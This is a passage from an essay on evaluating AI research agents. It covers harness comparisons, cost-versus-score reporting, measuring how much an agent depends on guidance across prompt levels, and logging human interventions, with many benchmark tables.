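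The other component test of SciNav probably overstates the effect of the step that improves working programs. Turning the step off lowered success from 57.1% to 45.2%, but the test covered only 40 tasks that SciNav or a baseline had already solved at least once. If the step makes no difference on the other 62 tasks, it adds about five points on the whole benchmark, not 12. The models also date from early 2025 or before, so the results are weak evidence of whether a current model needs this help.

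### Field knowledge in the harness

The hardest thing to keep equal is knowledge of the field. Suppose a physics group's harness includes the instruction "allow for a constant background when fitting decay times". On the muon task, the custom agent will beat Claude Code, but the sentence may have done all the work. The control is to give the off-the-shelf agent the same text. The total gain then splits into two parts:

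Y(custom, text) − Y(general, no text) = [Y(general, text) − Y(general, no text)] + [Y(custom, text) − Y(general, text)]

Here Y is the score of a harness with or without the field text. The first bracket is the gain from giving the text to a general harness, and the second is the further gain from the custom software when both agents have the text. If the general agent scores 50% alone and 66% with the text, and the custom agent scores 70%, then 16 points of the 20-point difference come from the text and four from the software.

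The harness's code may also contain field-specific knowledge. A tool called "fit_with_background" reveals the method as clearly as a written instruction would, and so does a check that rejects any fit without a background. The off-the-shelf agent should therefore get the field-specific scripts, worked examples and reference documents too. The comparison then measures what the harness itself contributes, such as when it shows the model advice or how it recovers from a crash.

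A physicist choosing between two finished agents doesn't care whether field knowledge or another part of the agent helped, because field knowledge is part of the product. But if the text containing that knowledge produces the gain, the custom harness's developers can paste it into any harness and stop maintaining their own. The text may also contain the solution to a test task, if its author had seen the tasks.

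The benefit of such text varies widely. Expert notes raised the best original ScienceAgentBench score by only two points, while instructions based on earlier logs nearly doubled the improvement that Claude Opus 4.6 made to published scientific models. A group therefore has to run the control on its own tasks.

### What ResearchClawBench can attribute

*ResearchClawBench* offers a partial test of whether specialized research harnesses help. It ran seven agents on its 40 tasks, and six of them used GPT-5.4. It also ran 17 models, including GPT-5.4, in ResearchHarness, a light harness with web search, file tools and a command line. This gives eight results for one model, counting two versions of EvoScientist:

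| Harness running GPT-5.4 | Designed for | Score |
|---|---|---|
| EvoScientist v0.1.1 | Research | 18.8 |
| Codex | Programming | 18.4 |
| OpenClaw | General use | 16.6 |
| ResearchClaw | Research | 16.3 |
| EvoScientist v0.0.4 | Research | 15.5 |
| ResearchHarness | Testing models | 15.3 |
| ARIS Codex | Research, on top of Codex | 13.6 |
| Nanobot | General use | 12.8 |

The specialized harnesses show no consistent advantage. The best one leads Codex by 0.4 points, and ARIS, which adds a research procedure to Codex, scored 4.8 points below Codex alone. The paper gives no error bars, but it reports that different agents' scores rise and fall together across tasks, with a median correlation of 0.77. If scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 12 points (an assumed figure), the standard error of a difference is

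12 × √(2 × (1 − 0.77)/40) ≈ 1.3 points

A 95% interval is then about ±2.5 points. EvoScientist's lead is well within this range, while ARIS's deficit is outside it.

Claude Code had the highest score, 21.5, but it ran Claude Opus 4.6 while Codex ran GPT-5.4, so its 3.1-point lead over Codex could come from the model, the harness or both. In ResearchHarness, Opus 4.6 scored 19.9 and GPT-5.4 scored 15.3. That 4.6-point gap is larger than Claude Code's lead over Codex, so the model alone could explain the lead. Running GPT-5.4 in Claude Code, or Opus 4.6 in Codex, would help separate the two effects.

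The comparison also can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of field knowledge, because Codex did not get the other harnesses' instructions. This matters because the failures were mostly scientific. Agents rarely failed to run their code, but they chose the wrong experimental procedure, produced evidence that did not match the paper's, or missed the central finding. On a quantum-computing task, OpenClaw got the best score of any agent, 27 points, because it plotted the main trend, but it left out most of the cross-checks. A harness with a list of those checks would score higher, but Codex might too if it had the same list.

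### A custom harness for geochemistry

In some fields, the main argument for a custom harness is its lower cost. Zhang, Qomi and colleagues (2026), in *PHREEQC-MCQ-200*, built one to run PHREEQC, a program that simulates the chemistry of water and minerals. Their benchmark has 200 multiple-choice questions from 21 scenarios. The agent writes an input file, runs the simulation and finds the answer in the output, using four tools and at most 24 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 84% with this harness and 37% when it answered without the simulator.

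On 50 of the questions, the custom harness got 2.7 to 3.3 times as many correct answers per token as Claude Code and Codex. Codex scored higher, but it ran with a different reasoning setting. More reasoning uses more tokens and can also raise accuracy, so the comparison doesn't show how much of either difference comes from the harness.

Ranking agents by tokens per correct answer can also put the less accurate one first. Suppose one agent uses 4 million tokens to answer 40 questions correctly and another uses 12 million to answer 45. The first uses 100,000 tokens per correct answer and the second about 267,000. A researcher who needs the five extra answers may still prefer the second agent, even though each extra answer takes 1.6 million tokens.

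The study's component test is more informative. PHREEQC's output can run to hundreds of thousands of characters. One version of the harness gives the model an outline and lets it look up sections, and the other inserts up to 100,000 characters of raw output:

| Model | With outline | With raw output |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.0% | 83.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 70.0% |
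| GPT-5.2 | 54.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 54.0% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 23.5% | 47.0% |

The outline reduced input tokens by 11% to 57% for the three strongest models without lowering accuracy, but it harmed the others. Gemini looked things up so often that it reached the 24-step limit on 117 questions, compared with 57 with raw output. A group that had tested this feature only on GPT-5.1 would have rejected it, so the protocol specifies a current model.

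Zhang, Qomi and colleagues also argue that tools can do harm, because every agent got some questions wrong that its model had answered correctly without the simulator. Much of this is probably because the models' earlier correct answers included lucky guesses. GPT-5.4 answered 54 questions correctly without tools, about as many as it would have by guessing among four options. An agent that is right 72.5% of the time would miss about 15 of any 54 questions, and the GPT-5.4 agent missed 19.

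### When the budgets don't match

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to interpret a comparison with unequal budgets. The benchmark covers business software, not science. An agent interviews a simulated client, then builds a second agent for a job such as checking invoices. Each agent under test builds three versions, and the score for each test case is the lowest of the three, so one broken version gives the whole job a zero.

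The custom harness had limits on time, turns and tokens, which the researchers did not impose on Claude Code or Codex. They ran each harness with and without "optimization", in which the agent writes its own tests and improves its work against them:

| Model and setting | Custom harness | Vendor harness | Vendor's token use relative to custom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, optimization on | 44.7% | 59.1% | 2.0× |
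| Opus 5, optimization off | 55.7% | 51.7% | 0.9× |
| Opus 4.8, optimization on | 34.9% | 43.2% | 3.1× |
| Opus 4.8, optimization off | 39.9% | 48.7% | About 3× |
| GPT-5.5, optimization on | 10.1% | 22.3% | Not recorded |
| GPT-5.5, optimization off | 11.9% | 33.3% | Not recorded |

The custom harness won only in the second row, where both agents used about the same number of tokens. Most of this reversal comes from the invoice job, where some versions returned their answers in the wrong format. Without that job, Claude Code leads by 7.5 points with optimization on and by 2.2 with it off, so the second row is weak evidence that Claude Code wins by using more tokens.

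Setting the same token limit for both harnesses would not have made them use the same number of tokens either. Some harnesses stop earlier than others, and the custom harness never reached its limit, so raising that limit would have changed nothing. An evaluator can instead run each harness at several budgets, or let the one that uses fewer tokens make extra attempts and choose among them by a rule fixed in advance.

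In a separate test, Srivastava and colleagues gave the agents the full specification, so they did not have to interview the client. With optimization on, this raised Opus 5's score in the custom harness from 44.7% to 62.5%, a larger gain than it got from switching to Claude Code. The researchers did not test whether the gain exceeded the variation between builds, but scores rose in all four of their comparisons.

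The results also support keeping development and test tasks apart. When Opus 4.8 improved its work against tests it had written, its score on those tests rose by an average of 16.9 points per build, but the gain on the benchmark's hidden test cases was 3.2 points.

The logs show one fault that came from the custom harness's design. A coordinating agent writes instructions for a second agent, which writes the code. In 29 of 292 builds, the instructions left out the name of the field containing the attached file, so the finished product never read the document it was supposed to review. Opus 5 never left the name out in 18 relevant builds, so fixing this fault would help weaker models but would not close Opus 5's gap.

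### Reporting score against cost

Money is a better common measure than tokens, because token prices differ. Most of an agent's input is earlier context that the provider has stored, or cached, and charges less for. Srivastava and colleagues calculate the cost of a build as

C = [p_in(N_in − N_cached) + p_cached·N_cached + p_out·N_out]/10⁶

where N is a number of tokens and p is the price per million. Suppose a run takes in 2 million tokens, 1.8 million of them cached, and puts out 20,000. At prices of $5, $0.50 and $25, it costs $1.00 + $0.90 + $0.50 = $2.40. Without caching it would cost $10.50, so a harness that keeps rewriting its context can use fewer tokens and still cost more.

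The evaluator then plots each agent's score against its cost. An agent is on the cost-performance frontier if no other agent does at least as well for less money. The three-by-three software grid from the previous section shows what this adds. These are the scores and total costs that Zhang and colleagues report:

| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5%, $12.54 | 56.5%, $13.86 | 65.5%, $21.39 |
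| GPT-5.4 | 55.0%, $34.19 | 58.5%, $22.19 | 63.5%, $23.05 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0%, $24.29 | 59.0%, $30.45 | 60.5%, $33.83 |

Only the three GLM-5.1 agents are on the cost-score frontier. GLM-5.1 in the full harness costs less and scores higher than every agent that uses another model, though its two-point lead over GPT-5.4 could be due to chance. The full harness cut GPT-5.4's costs by a third but raised GLM-5.1's by 71%, so testing it with one model would not have predicted its effect on the other's costs.

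When one agent scores higher than another but costs more, the useful figure is the price of the extra score. Ai2's *AstaBench update spring 2026* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 58.0% on a benchmark of scientific research tasks at $3.54 per problem, while GPT-5.5 scored 52.9% at $1.61. Opus costs $1.93 more per problem for 5.1 more points, or about $38 for each additional problem's worth of credit. That is cheap if a failed analysis wastes a researcher's afternoon. Asta v0, Ai2's own research agent, scored 53.0%, almost the same as GPT-5.5.

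### Isolating one research skill

A full research task mixes many skills, so a higher score doesn't show which one improved. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) isolates the skill of choosing experiments by holding the rest of the work constant. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes experiments in general terms and never writes or runs experiment code. A second agent, the Coder, which always uses Claude Opus 4.8, implements and runs each experiment and reports the results. The Researcher can't see the Coder's code or the test data, and all computing time for experiments and scoring counts toward the budget.

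People can take the Researcher's place, and the Coder isn't told whether it is working for a person or a model. On eight AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt by any of 24 experts on each task. This is strong evidence that the model chooses experiments well, because people and models had the same help with coding.

The result still depends on the Coder. A Claude model may do better with descriptions written by another Claude model than with a person's, even when the authorship is hidden. Repeating part of the test with another company's model as the Coder would show whether this affects the result.

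To test whether a custom harness plans experiments better than a general agent, a developer can use the same design and have the harness's planner and the general agent send their requests to the same fixed Coder. On the muon task, the Coder would run any requested fit, so the score would show which planner requested a plot and then a background term.

### The harness disclosure card

The harness card that Zhang and colleagues ask for has seven parts. The right-hand column describes the full harness from their grid:

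| Part | Minimum contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Computer environment, file and network access, time and step limits | Isolated container; 50 steps of up to 120 seconds |
| Tools | List and descriptions, selection rules, error messages | Task-relevant tools with short descriptions |
| Context | Size limit, ordering, summaries, retrieval, memory, caching | 32,000 tokens; summaries of old steps; retrieval of the five most relevant |
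| Scheduling | Loop, stopping rule, retries, delegation, rollback | Three tries; can go back up to three saved states |
| Observability | Logs, saved states, whether others can audit failures | Full logs; last ten states |
| Verification | Output checks, self-checks, tests, detection of loops | A self-check at every step and full output validation |
| Governance | Permissions, side effects, passwords, human approval | A list of permitted tools |

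This list's minimum fields leave out the text of the harness's instructions. That is a serious gap for research agents, because the instructions are where domain knowledge is most likely to be. A group claiming that its harness improves research should publish that text in full, along with any domain-specific scripts and examples. It should also report the exact model version and reasoning setting, the development tasks, the number of harness versions it tried, and the tokens and money each agent used.

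### One harness for all models, or the best for each

The protocol compares harnesses using one model. To compare models, the evaluator has to choose between running them all in one harness and running each in the harness that suits it best. This choice can reverse a ranking. In the custom harness that Srivastava and colleagues built, Kimi K3 scored 31.3% in its better setting, 19 points ahead of GPT-5.5 at 11.9%. In Codex, GPT-5.5 scored 33.3%, two points ahead of Kimi K3, which was run only in the custom harness.

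A locked harness suits some models better than others and, as Zhang and colleagues point out, excludes real improvements in harnesses. Letting each model use its best harness avoids both problems but rewards whoever searches hardest. A company that tries 50 harnesses will find a better one than a university group that tries two, and some of its lead will be due to luck.

A laboratory choosing an agent should test each model in its best harness, because the laboratory will use the model and harness together. Each developer should choose its harness using the development tasks, under the same spending limit, before anyone runs the test. To compare the models themselves, it is better to run them all in the same locked harness, and then again in a second, quite different one. If the order changes, the evaluator should report both rankings and not name a winner.

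## Measuring dependence on guidance by withdrawing it

A good score can depend heavily on the wording of the task, as when the muon task mentions the constant background. Some benchmarks always give this kind of help. *BixBench3* (2026), which covers computational biology, names the tools, parameters and filtering rules for every task, so its scores don't measure how well the same agents would do without that information.

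To find out, an evaluator writes several versions of the task description that give less and less of the method, and keeps the goal, data, required outputs and scoring the same. If S(g) is an agent's average score at guidance level g, the loss from withdrawing guidance is

D(g) = S(full) − S(g)

Chen and colleagues compared two levels of guidance by testing agents with and without optional expert notes. Testing more levels can show which part of the guidance an agent needs.

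### Four levels of guidance

The largest such experiment covers 60 tasks in 11 fields, from mathematics to robotics. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ASI-Bench*, wrote four prompts for each task and tested 18 agents, all but one of them with three runs:

| Level | What the prompt gives | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | The full procedure | 50.91 |
| B2 | The method, without the steps | 29.10 |
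| B3 | Only the goal, data and required outputs | 26.62 |
| B4 | The same as B3, plus distracting material | 26.99 |

In one task, the agent gets snapshots of a changing two-dimensional pattern and has to predict a later one. At B1, the prompt supplies the partial differential equation that governs the pattern. In standard notation it is

∂u/∂t = −αu − u_xx − μu_yy − νu_xxxx − 2γu_xxyy − δu_yyyy + ∇²f

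Here u is the value of the pattern at each point, subscripts on u denote derivatives, and f is a weighted sum of u_x², u_x·u_y and u_y². The second-derivative terms make long ripples grow, and the fourth-derivative terms damp short ones. Halving a ripple's length makes this damping 16 times as fast, so a simple solver would need tiny time steps. To avoid this, the B1 prompt specifies ETDRK4, a solver that treats the linear terms exactly, and includes its formulas.

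The B2 prompt leaves out the equation as well as the formulas. It describes the equation's terms in words, such as weak damping and fourth-order dissipation, and suggests several families of solver. The coefficients are in a file under neutral names, so the agent must match each one to its term. The B3 prompt also leaves out what kind of equation to look for. The B4 prompt adds descriptions of unrelated equations, wrong suggestions ("maybe it is phase-field or Cahn-Hilliard?") and chatter about sports and markets.

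The distracting material made no measurable difference. The test was fairly mild, because the wrong suggestions were tentative and much of the other material was obviously irrelevant. Confident bad advice from a supervisor might do more harm.

### Comparing the agents

These are the average scores of all 18 agents. The words in brackets are reasoning settings, and "ultra" is the higher one.

| Model | Harness | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
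|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (ultra) | Codex | 71.8 | 49.6 | 51.6 | 50.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (xhigh) | Codex | 62.8 | 43.0 | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | Codex | 57.6 | 35.3 | 29.3 | 30.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 72.3 | 45.8 | 40.7 | 42.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | Claude Code | 63.1 | 35.5 | 33.1 | 35.0 |
| Kimi K3 | Claude Code | 55.8 | 35.2 | 27.8 | 29.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Code | 54.0 | 30.8 | 30.3 | 27.3 |
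| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 52.5 | 36.3 | 31.7 | 29.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Code | 51.9 | 26.5 | 24.8 | 24.4 |
| Kimi K2.7 | Claude Code | 44.4 | 23.8 | 19.8 | 21.3 |
| MiniMax M3 | Claude Code | 43.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Code | 43.0 | 18.8 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | Claude Code | 41.7 | 18.5 | 16.5 | 16.3 |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi Code | 56.2 | 34.1 | 28.2 | 26.5 |
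| Kimi K2.7 | Kimi Code | 30.0 | 17.0 | 15.7 | 16.2 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | MiMo Code | 27.7 | 11.3 | 11.5 | 14.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | OpenHands | 50.6 | 24.9 | 21.9 | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | OpenHands | 37.8 | 16.7 | 15.8 | 16.3 |

With the full procedure (B1), Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (ultra) are practically tied. With the goal alone, GPT-5.6 Sol leads by 11 points. A benchmark with only B1 prompts would have missed this difference. The two models ran in different harnesses, and Opus 5 had only one run, so the gap may not come from the models alone.

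Among the ten models in Claude Code, Opus 5 scores highest at every level but also loses the most between B1 and B3, 31.6 points. Opus 4.8 loses the least, 20.8 points. A large loss therefore doesn't mean that an agent is worse without help, since a weak agent has fewer points to lose. Dividing the B3 score by the B1 score doesn't solve this. Kimi K2.7 keeps 52% of its B1 score in Kimi Code and only 44% in Claude Code, although it scores higher in Claude Code at all four levels.

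The loss also depends on the harness. Five models ran in both Claude Code and another harness. Claude Code's advantage fell from 14.4 points with the full procedure to 4.1 with the goal alone for Kimi K2.7, and from 14.0 to 5.0 for MiMo V2.5 Pro. Perhaps a good harness helps most when the agent already has a plan to carry out. For Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, each model's scores in its two harnesses were within about three points of each other at every level of guidance.

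All these models came out before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so current agents would probably score higher.

### Is carrying out a method harder than choosing it?

Removing the steps accounts for about 90% of the average loss, and then removing the method accounts for the other 10%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle for agents is turning a method into a working procedure, not choosing the method.

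A simple model gives some support to this. Suppose an agent earns its B1 score only if it chooses a suitable method, with probability m, and then works out the steps correctly, with probability e. At B2 the prompt supplies the method, so

e = 29.10/50.91 ≈ 0.57 and m = 26.62/29.10 ≈ 0.91

By this estimate, agents go wrong on the steps 43% of the time and on the method only 9% of the time. Naming the method has a small but fairly consistent effect, since 15 of the 18 agents scored lower when the method was not named.

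But the steps contain scientific choices too. In the pattern task, B2 removes both the exact equation and the solver's formulas that B1 provides. Choosing the right equation is a scientific decision, yet any drop in performance from having to find it is counted as difficulty carrying out the method. A fairer test would add one level that gives the equation but no solver, and another that gives the solver but no equation.

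Naming the method also increased token use. Agents used an average of 6.91 million tokens per task at B2, compared with 4.35 million at B1 and about 5.4 million at B3. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a named method can commit an agent to one approach while leaving it to reconstruct the details. If so, the gap between B2 and B3 is small partly because naming the method hinders agents as well as helping them.

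The conclusion also applies only to choosing a method for a goal someone else has set. Choosing what to investigate seems to be much harder. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records of real biology projects up to a decision and asked what to do next. The agents met 47% of the criteria for identifying what something was, but 21% of those for choosing, committing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

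### Help with the method or help with the scorer

A full procedure can raise a score without teaching the agent any science, because it also shows what the scorer will accept. Suppose the reference lifetime for the muon task comes from a fit that starts at 1 µs. An agent told to start there will get closer to the reference than one that starts at 0.5 µs, even though 0.5 µs is a sensible choice. In the pattern task, the results of two sound solvers can slowly diverge, so an agent told which solver to use has an advantage if that solver produced the reference.

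This effect can be large in software tasks. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) separates hints about what the tests require from hints about the solution. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 55.9% of 68 SWE-bench Pro tasks with no hints, and 73.5% when it got the names, locations and input formats of the functions that the hidden tests use, but no description of how they should work. The exact gain is uncertain with one run per task, but the 12-task increase suggests that many of the original failures came from having to guess what the tests required.

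To prevent this, the lower guidance levels should keep everything that the scorer checks. *CompMat-Bench* (Zhang, Felix and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to 94 tasks in computational materials science. In one task, the agent calculates the energies of magnetic waves in a crystal. The reduced prompt leaves out how to derive them but still defines the quantities to report. In 42 of the tasks, nothing could be removed under this rule, which shows how often a method is also part of the specification.

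The researchers also joined related tasks into eight longer workflows, in which the agent runs all the simulations itself. They ran each workflow three times. The single-task figures cover the 52 tasks whose two prompts differ:

| Model | Single tasks, full | Single tasks, reduced | Workflows, full | Workflows, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88% | 88% | 92% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90% | 83% | 79% | 54% |
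| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 63% | 54% | 42% | 50% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did not need the extra guidance on single tasks. On the workflows, it had four fewer successes out of 24 without it. That difference could be chance, although Gemini 4 Argon's success rate also fell, from 100% to 88%. The results suggest that strong agents can fill in one missing method but sometimes fail when they have to fill in several in a row.

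Part of the 22-point loss between B1 and B2 on ASI-Bench therefore probably comes from ambiguity about the scorer. How much is unclear, because ASI-Bench tasks are long and their B2 prompts leave out more. An extra level could measure this by giving the agent the goal and every definition and convention the scorer uses, but no method. Any gain over B3 would then come from removing ambiguity.

### Removing code instead of instructions

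Code is also a form of guidance. *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoExperiment, which removes functions from the published code of four machine-learning papers. The agent gets the remaining code, the command that runs the experiments, and the paper with its numerical results removed. It has to rewrite the missing functions, and it passes if every result is within 5% of the original code's. The evaluator can choose from 85 functions and make the task harder by removing more at once.

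With one function missing, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 36.5% of the tasks. With two missing it passed 9.6%, and with five most models were close to zero. These models are long out of date, but the decline is still informative. If an agent has a 36.5% chance of getting each function right and needs two, it should pass 0.365², or 13%, of the time. So most of the fall is what you would expect from having to succeed twice, and isn't evidence that each function becomes much harder when the other is missing.

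The code and the paper can also substitute for each other. When one function was missing, GPT-4o passed 35.3% of the tasks with the paper and 34.1% without it, because it could often infer the function from the surrounding code. When four were missing, it passed none without the paper. An evaluator who withdraws instructions but leaves helpful code in place may therefore underestimate how much guidance the agent uses.

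### Adding a one-sentence hint

An evaluator can also start with no guidance and add a little. This helps show whether an agent failed because it lacked some knowledge or because it did not use what it knew.

LabBench has 20 tasks from drug discovery and genomics, each with 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory actually decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of them and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. Reilly and colleagues then took five central decisions that all five of their agents had got wrong, and added one sentence to each task for GPT-6 Astra. It got all five right, and its scores on the whole tasks rose too:

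| Task | Without hint | With hint |
|---|---|---|
| Next two drug-response experiments | 20% | 75% |
| Review of a chromosome model | 23% | 64% |
| Candidate coding transcripts | 50% | 82% |
| Evidence for a DNA motif | 35% | 60% |
| Choice of library preparation | 35% | 40% |

In the first task, one of four cell-killing treatments strongly activated a signalling pathway, but nobody had tested whether the pathway caused the deaths. Four of the five agents designed the right test and then ranked it second. The hint was "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander." It contains no biology, so GPT-6 Astra had the knowledge it needed to design the experiment. However, the hint supplies the principle for choosing between the two experiments, a choice the agents had got wrong.

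GPT-6 Astra attempted each task only once with the hint and did not repeat the tasks without it. If it had a 50% chance of getting each decision right on any new attempt, it would get all five right about 3% of the time without help. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, but it could explain one or two of the five correct decisions. A better experiment would run each task several times with the hint, without it, and with an irrelevant sentence of the same length.

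An expert may need hours to find a hint that takes seconds to read. The people who wrote these hints knew the right decision and had seen how the agents missed it, but a supervisor on a new project would have neither advantage.

### Simulated researchers

In real projects, an agent can ask for the help it needs. *PersonaScienceBench* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a second language model that plays a researcher. It adapts 200 tasks from five benchmarks. In most of them, the agent proposes an approach, waits for the simulated researcher to approve it, does the work and then presents the result for review. In the 40 tasks from ASI-Bench, the agent sees the B3 prompt, and the simulated researcher can offer guidance from the B2 prompt as optional advice. The score therefore measures how well the agent works with help rather than alone.

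Another 40 tasks start from an incomplete or contradictory request, and the researcher has the correct version. For the incomplete ones, Wu and colleagues measure the share of the missing facts that the agent recovers:

F = 100 × (required facts recovered)/(required facts withheld)

Claude Opus 5.5 recovered 99% of the facts and GPT-5 nano recovered 63%. Recovering facts is a different skill from doing the science. Gemini 3 Flash recovered more facts than Gemini 3.7 Flash (90% compared with 75%), but it scored lower on average across all the tasks (32 compared with 48).

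The simulated researchers also had different personalities. Four main profiles specified details such as occupation, language and preferred style of conversation, and a fifth setting had no profile. GPT-6 Astra wrote more when the researcher preferred detailed explanations, but its average score barely changed, from 44.9 without a profile to 46.2 with one. The 95% intervals on both figures extend about seven points either way.

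The profiles are a poor guide to how real scientists behave, and Wu and colleagues say that they do not represent real researchers. One describes an agronomist with no formal education, a rural Eastern European woman over 85 whose main language is Mandarin. The same model also plays both the agent and the supervisor in each test, so a better agent gets a better supervisor, and the scores can't separate their effects.

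Even with a more realistic profile, a simulated researcher would see only what the agent chooses to share, while a physicist can open the files. Agents often overlook warnings in their own output. In one CompMat-Bench workflow, nine of the 15 failed runs had printed either a quantity several times larger than in the successful runs or a notice that a calculation had not converged, but the agents continued. A simulated researcher who relied on the agent's summary would probably have missed these warnings too.

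Simulated help also leaves out problems that nobody has written down. For the incomplete requests, the simulator has the full specification and can supply the missing facts if the agent asks. Real supervisors may not know the answer, may change their minds about the goal, and may notice an odd plot before they can say what is wrong with it. They also have limited time, whereas a simulator answers at once.

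### The least guidance an agent needs

For someone deciding how closely to supervise an agent, the loss in points is less useful than the amount of guidance that makes the agent reliable enough. The evaluator can number the guidance levels from 0 upwards, let P(g) be the share of runs that succeed at level g, and choose a target q. The least sufficient guidance is then

G(q) = the lowest g for which P(g) and the success rates at all higher levels are at least q

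The condition on higher levels prevents one lucky result from determining the answer. If no level qualifies, the agent needs more help than the test provided.

Suppose two agents attempt the muon task 20 times at each of four levels:

| Level | Guidance | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goal and data only | 8 (40%) | 12 (60%) |
| 1 | A hint to look at the counts at long delays | 15 (75%) | 13 (65%) |
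| 2 | The method: an exponential with a constant background | 17 (85%) | 14 (70%) |
| 3 | The formula, fit range and software commands | 19 (95%) | 20 (100%) |

For a target of 80%, agent A needs level 2 and agent B needs level 3. Agent A is easier to supervise at this target, even though it loses more points between the top and bottom levels (55 versus 40). For a target of 60%, agent B needs no guidance and agent A needs the hint. The result means little unless the evaluator fixes the target in advance, based on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

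Measuring dependence this way also takes many runs. Agent A's 17 successes in 20 runs at level 2 are compatible with a true success rate from about 64% to 95%. The lower end of the 95% interval is above 80% only if all 20 runs succeed, whereas with 100 runs, 88 successes are enough.

ASI-Bench shows how a small difference in scores can change the level. It reports average scores, not success rates, but the same rule works with a target score of 50. GPT-5.6 Sol (ultra) scores 51.6 with the goal alone and 49.6 with the method named, so by the rule it needs the full procedure. However, the shortfall of 0.4 points is much smaller than the standard deviation of 2.3 points between its runs. An evaluator should therefore publish the scores at every level next to G(q). G(q) should also be calculated separately for each task, because an average can hide some tasks that need no guidance and others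 that the agent fails even with the full procedure.

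## Recording human interventions in real projects

An evaluator who withdraws guidance step by step knows how much help the agent had. In a real project, people help whenever they see a need, and afterwards they can rarely say how often they helped or how much it mattered. To find out, someone has to log the interventions during the work.

### What a log must hold

An intervention is any human input after the start that changes what the agent does. The log should also include inputs that changed nothing, because they show what kind of help was not enough. Each entry needs the time, the trigger, the kind of input, the minutes the person spent and the effect. For the muon task, a log might look like this:

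| Time | Trigger | Kind | Input | Minutes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 | Agent asks to install a library | Approval | "Yes" | 1 | Run continues |
| 10:40 | Fit gives 3.4 µs | Process prompt | "Check your work" | 5 | None |
| 10:55 | Still 3.4 µs | Pointer | "Look at the long delays" | 3 | Agent plots the counts |
| 11:10 | Agent can't explain the plot | Scientific idea | "Unrelated pulses add a constant" | 8 | Fit gives 2.55 µs |
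| 11:30 | Agent reports ± 0.02 µs | Rejection | "Too precise for 1,200 decays" | 10 | Agent corrects it to ± 0.15 µs |
| 11:50 | Plot has the wrong units | Own edit | Supervisor fixes the label | 2 | Result unchanged |

In a process prompt, the human tells the agent how to work but gives it no physics. In a pointer, the human tells it where to look, and in a scientific idea, what it would find there. The minutes recorded for each intervention should include the time spent noticing the problem, which is often much longer than the time spent typing the message.

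The harness should record the time of each intervention, because agents can make mistakes about their own history. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five runs in which agents chose a question and wrote a paper about it. The logs contain no research advice, only 19 fixed messages from a management agent, mostly to resume work after a usage limit. In three runs, the agent treated an old message as new and wrongly gave itself up to 260 seconds of extra time.

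*MatHarness* (Fei, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually strict log of human interventions. Its agent spent about two weeks simulating which metal comes to the surface of copper-zinc catalysts. People could send the agent a message or approve or reject a proposal, but they could not edit files or steer it without being recorded. Across 13,679 tool calls, the log shows 16 interventions: the initial specification, three local corrections, one constraint on the method, two changes of goal, and nine approvals or escalations.

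That is little intervention for such a long project, but the count doesn't show how much the people contributed. One of the nine approvals redirected computing time to a new series of calculations. The person may have contributed a scientific idea or just agreed to the agent's own plan, and only a record of what triggered the approval would show which. The published summary also omits how many minutes people spent on the interventions.

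### Classifying the entries

People who supervise an agent tend to have a view of how independent it was, so two other people should classify the entries.

1. Write a definition and an example for each kind of input, and a rule for mixed entries.
2. Have both people classify the same sample without seeing each other's labels or, if possible, whether the project succeeded.
3. Calculate Cohen's kappa, discuss the disagreements and revise the definitions.
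4. Repeat this on entries that the two have not discussed, and report the agreement on those.

*Who Is Doing the Thinking?* (2026), a study of students' prompts to AI, has a useful rule that a prompt with several parts gets the highest category any part supports. "Yes, but add a background term" would then count as a scientific idea, not an approval. A second author independently classified 261 of the prompts and agreed with the first on 87.4%. Both considered each prompt without the earlier conversation. This would not work for research, where "Try the other one" may be a minor request or the decisive idea, depending on what came before.

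Step 4 matters because people who have discussed an entry will probably agree on it the next time. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), two authors classified 100 suggestions, talked through their differences and then classified the same 100 again. The study reports kappas of 0.88 to 0.98, which may be higher than two people would reach on new entries. It also labels whether the AI adopted each suggestion fully, partly or not at all, a simple scale for the effect column of a log.

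Independent labels are most useful where a project's own description is open to dispute. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) lists every intervention in a project to design neural networks and states that none prescribed a new research direction. But in one, a person noticed that progress had stalled and changed the brief to favour new structures over tuning, which someone outside the project might well call a new direction.

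### Nguyen's cosmology software

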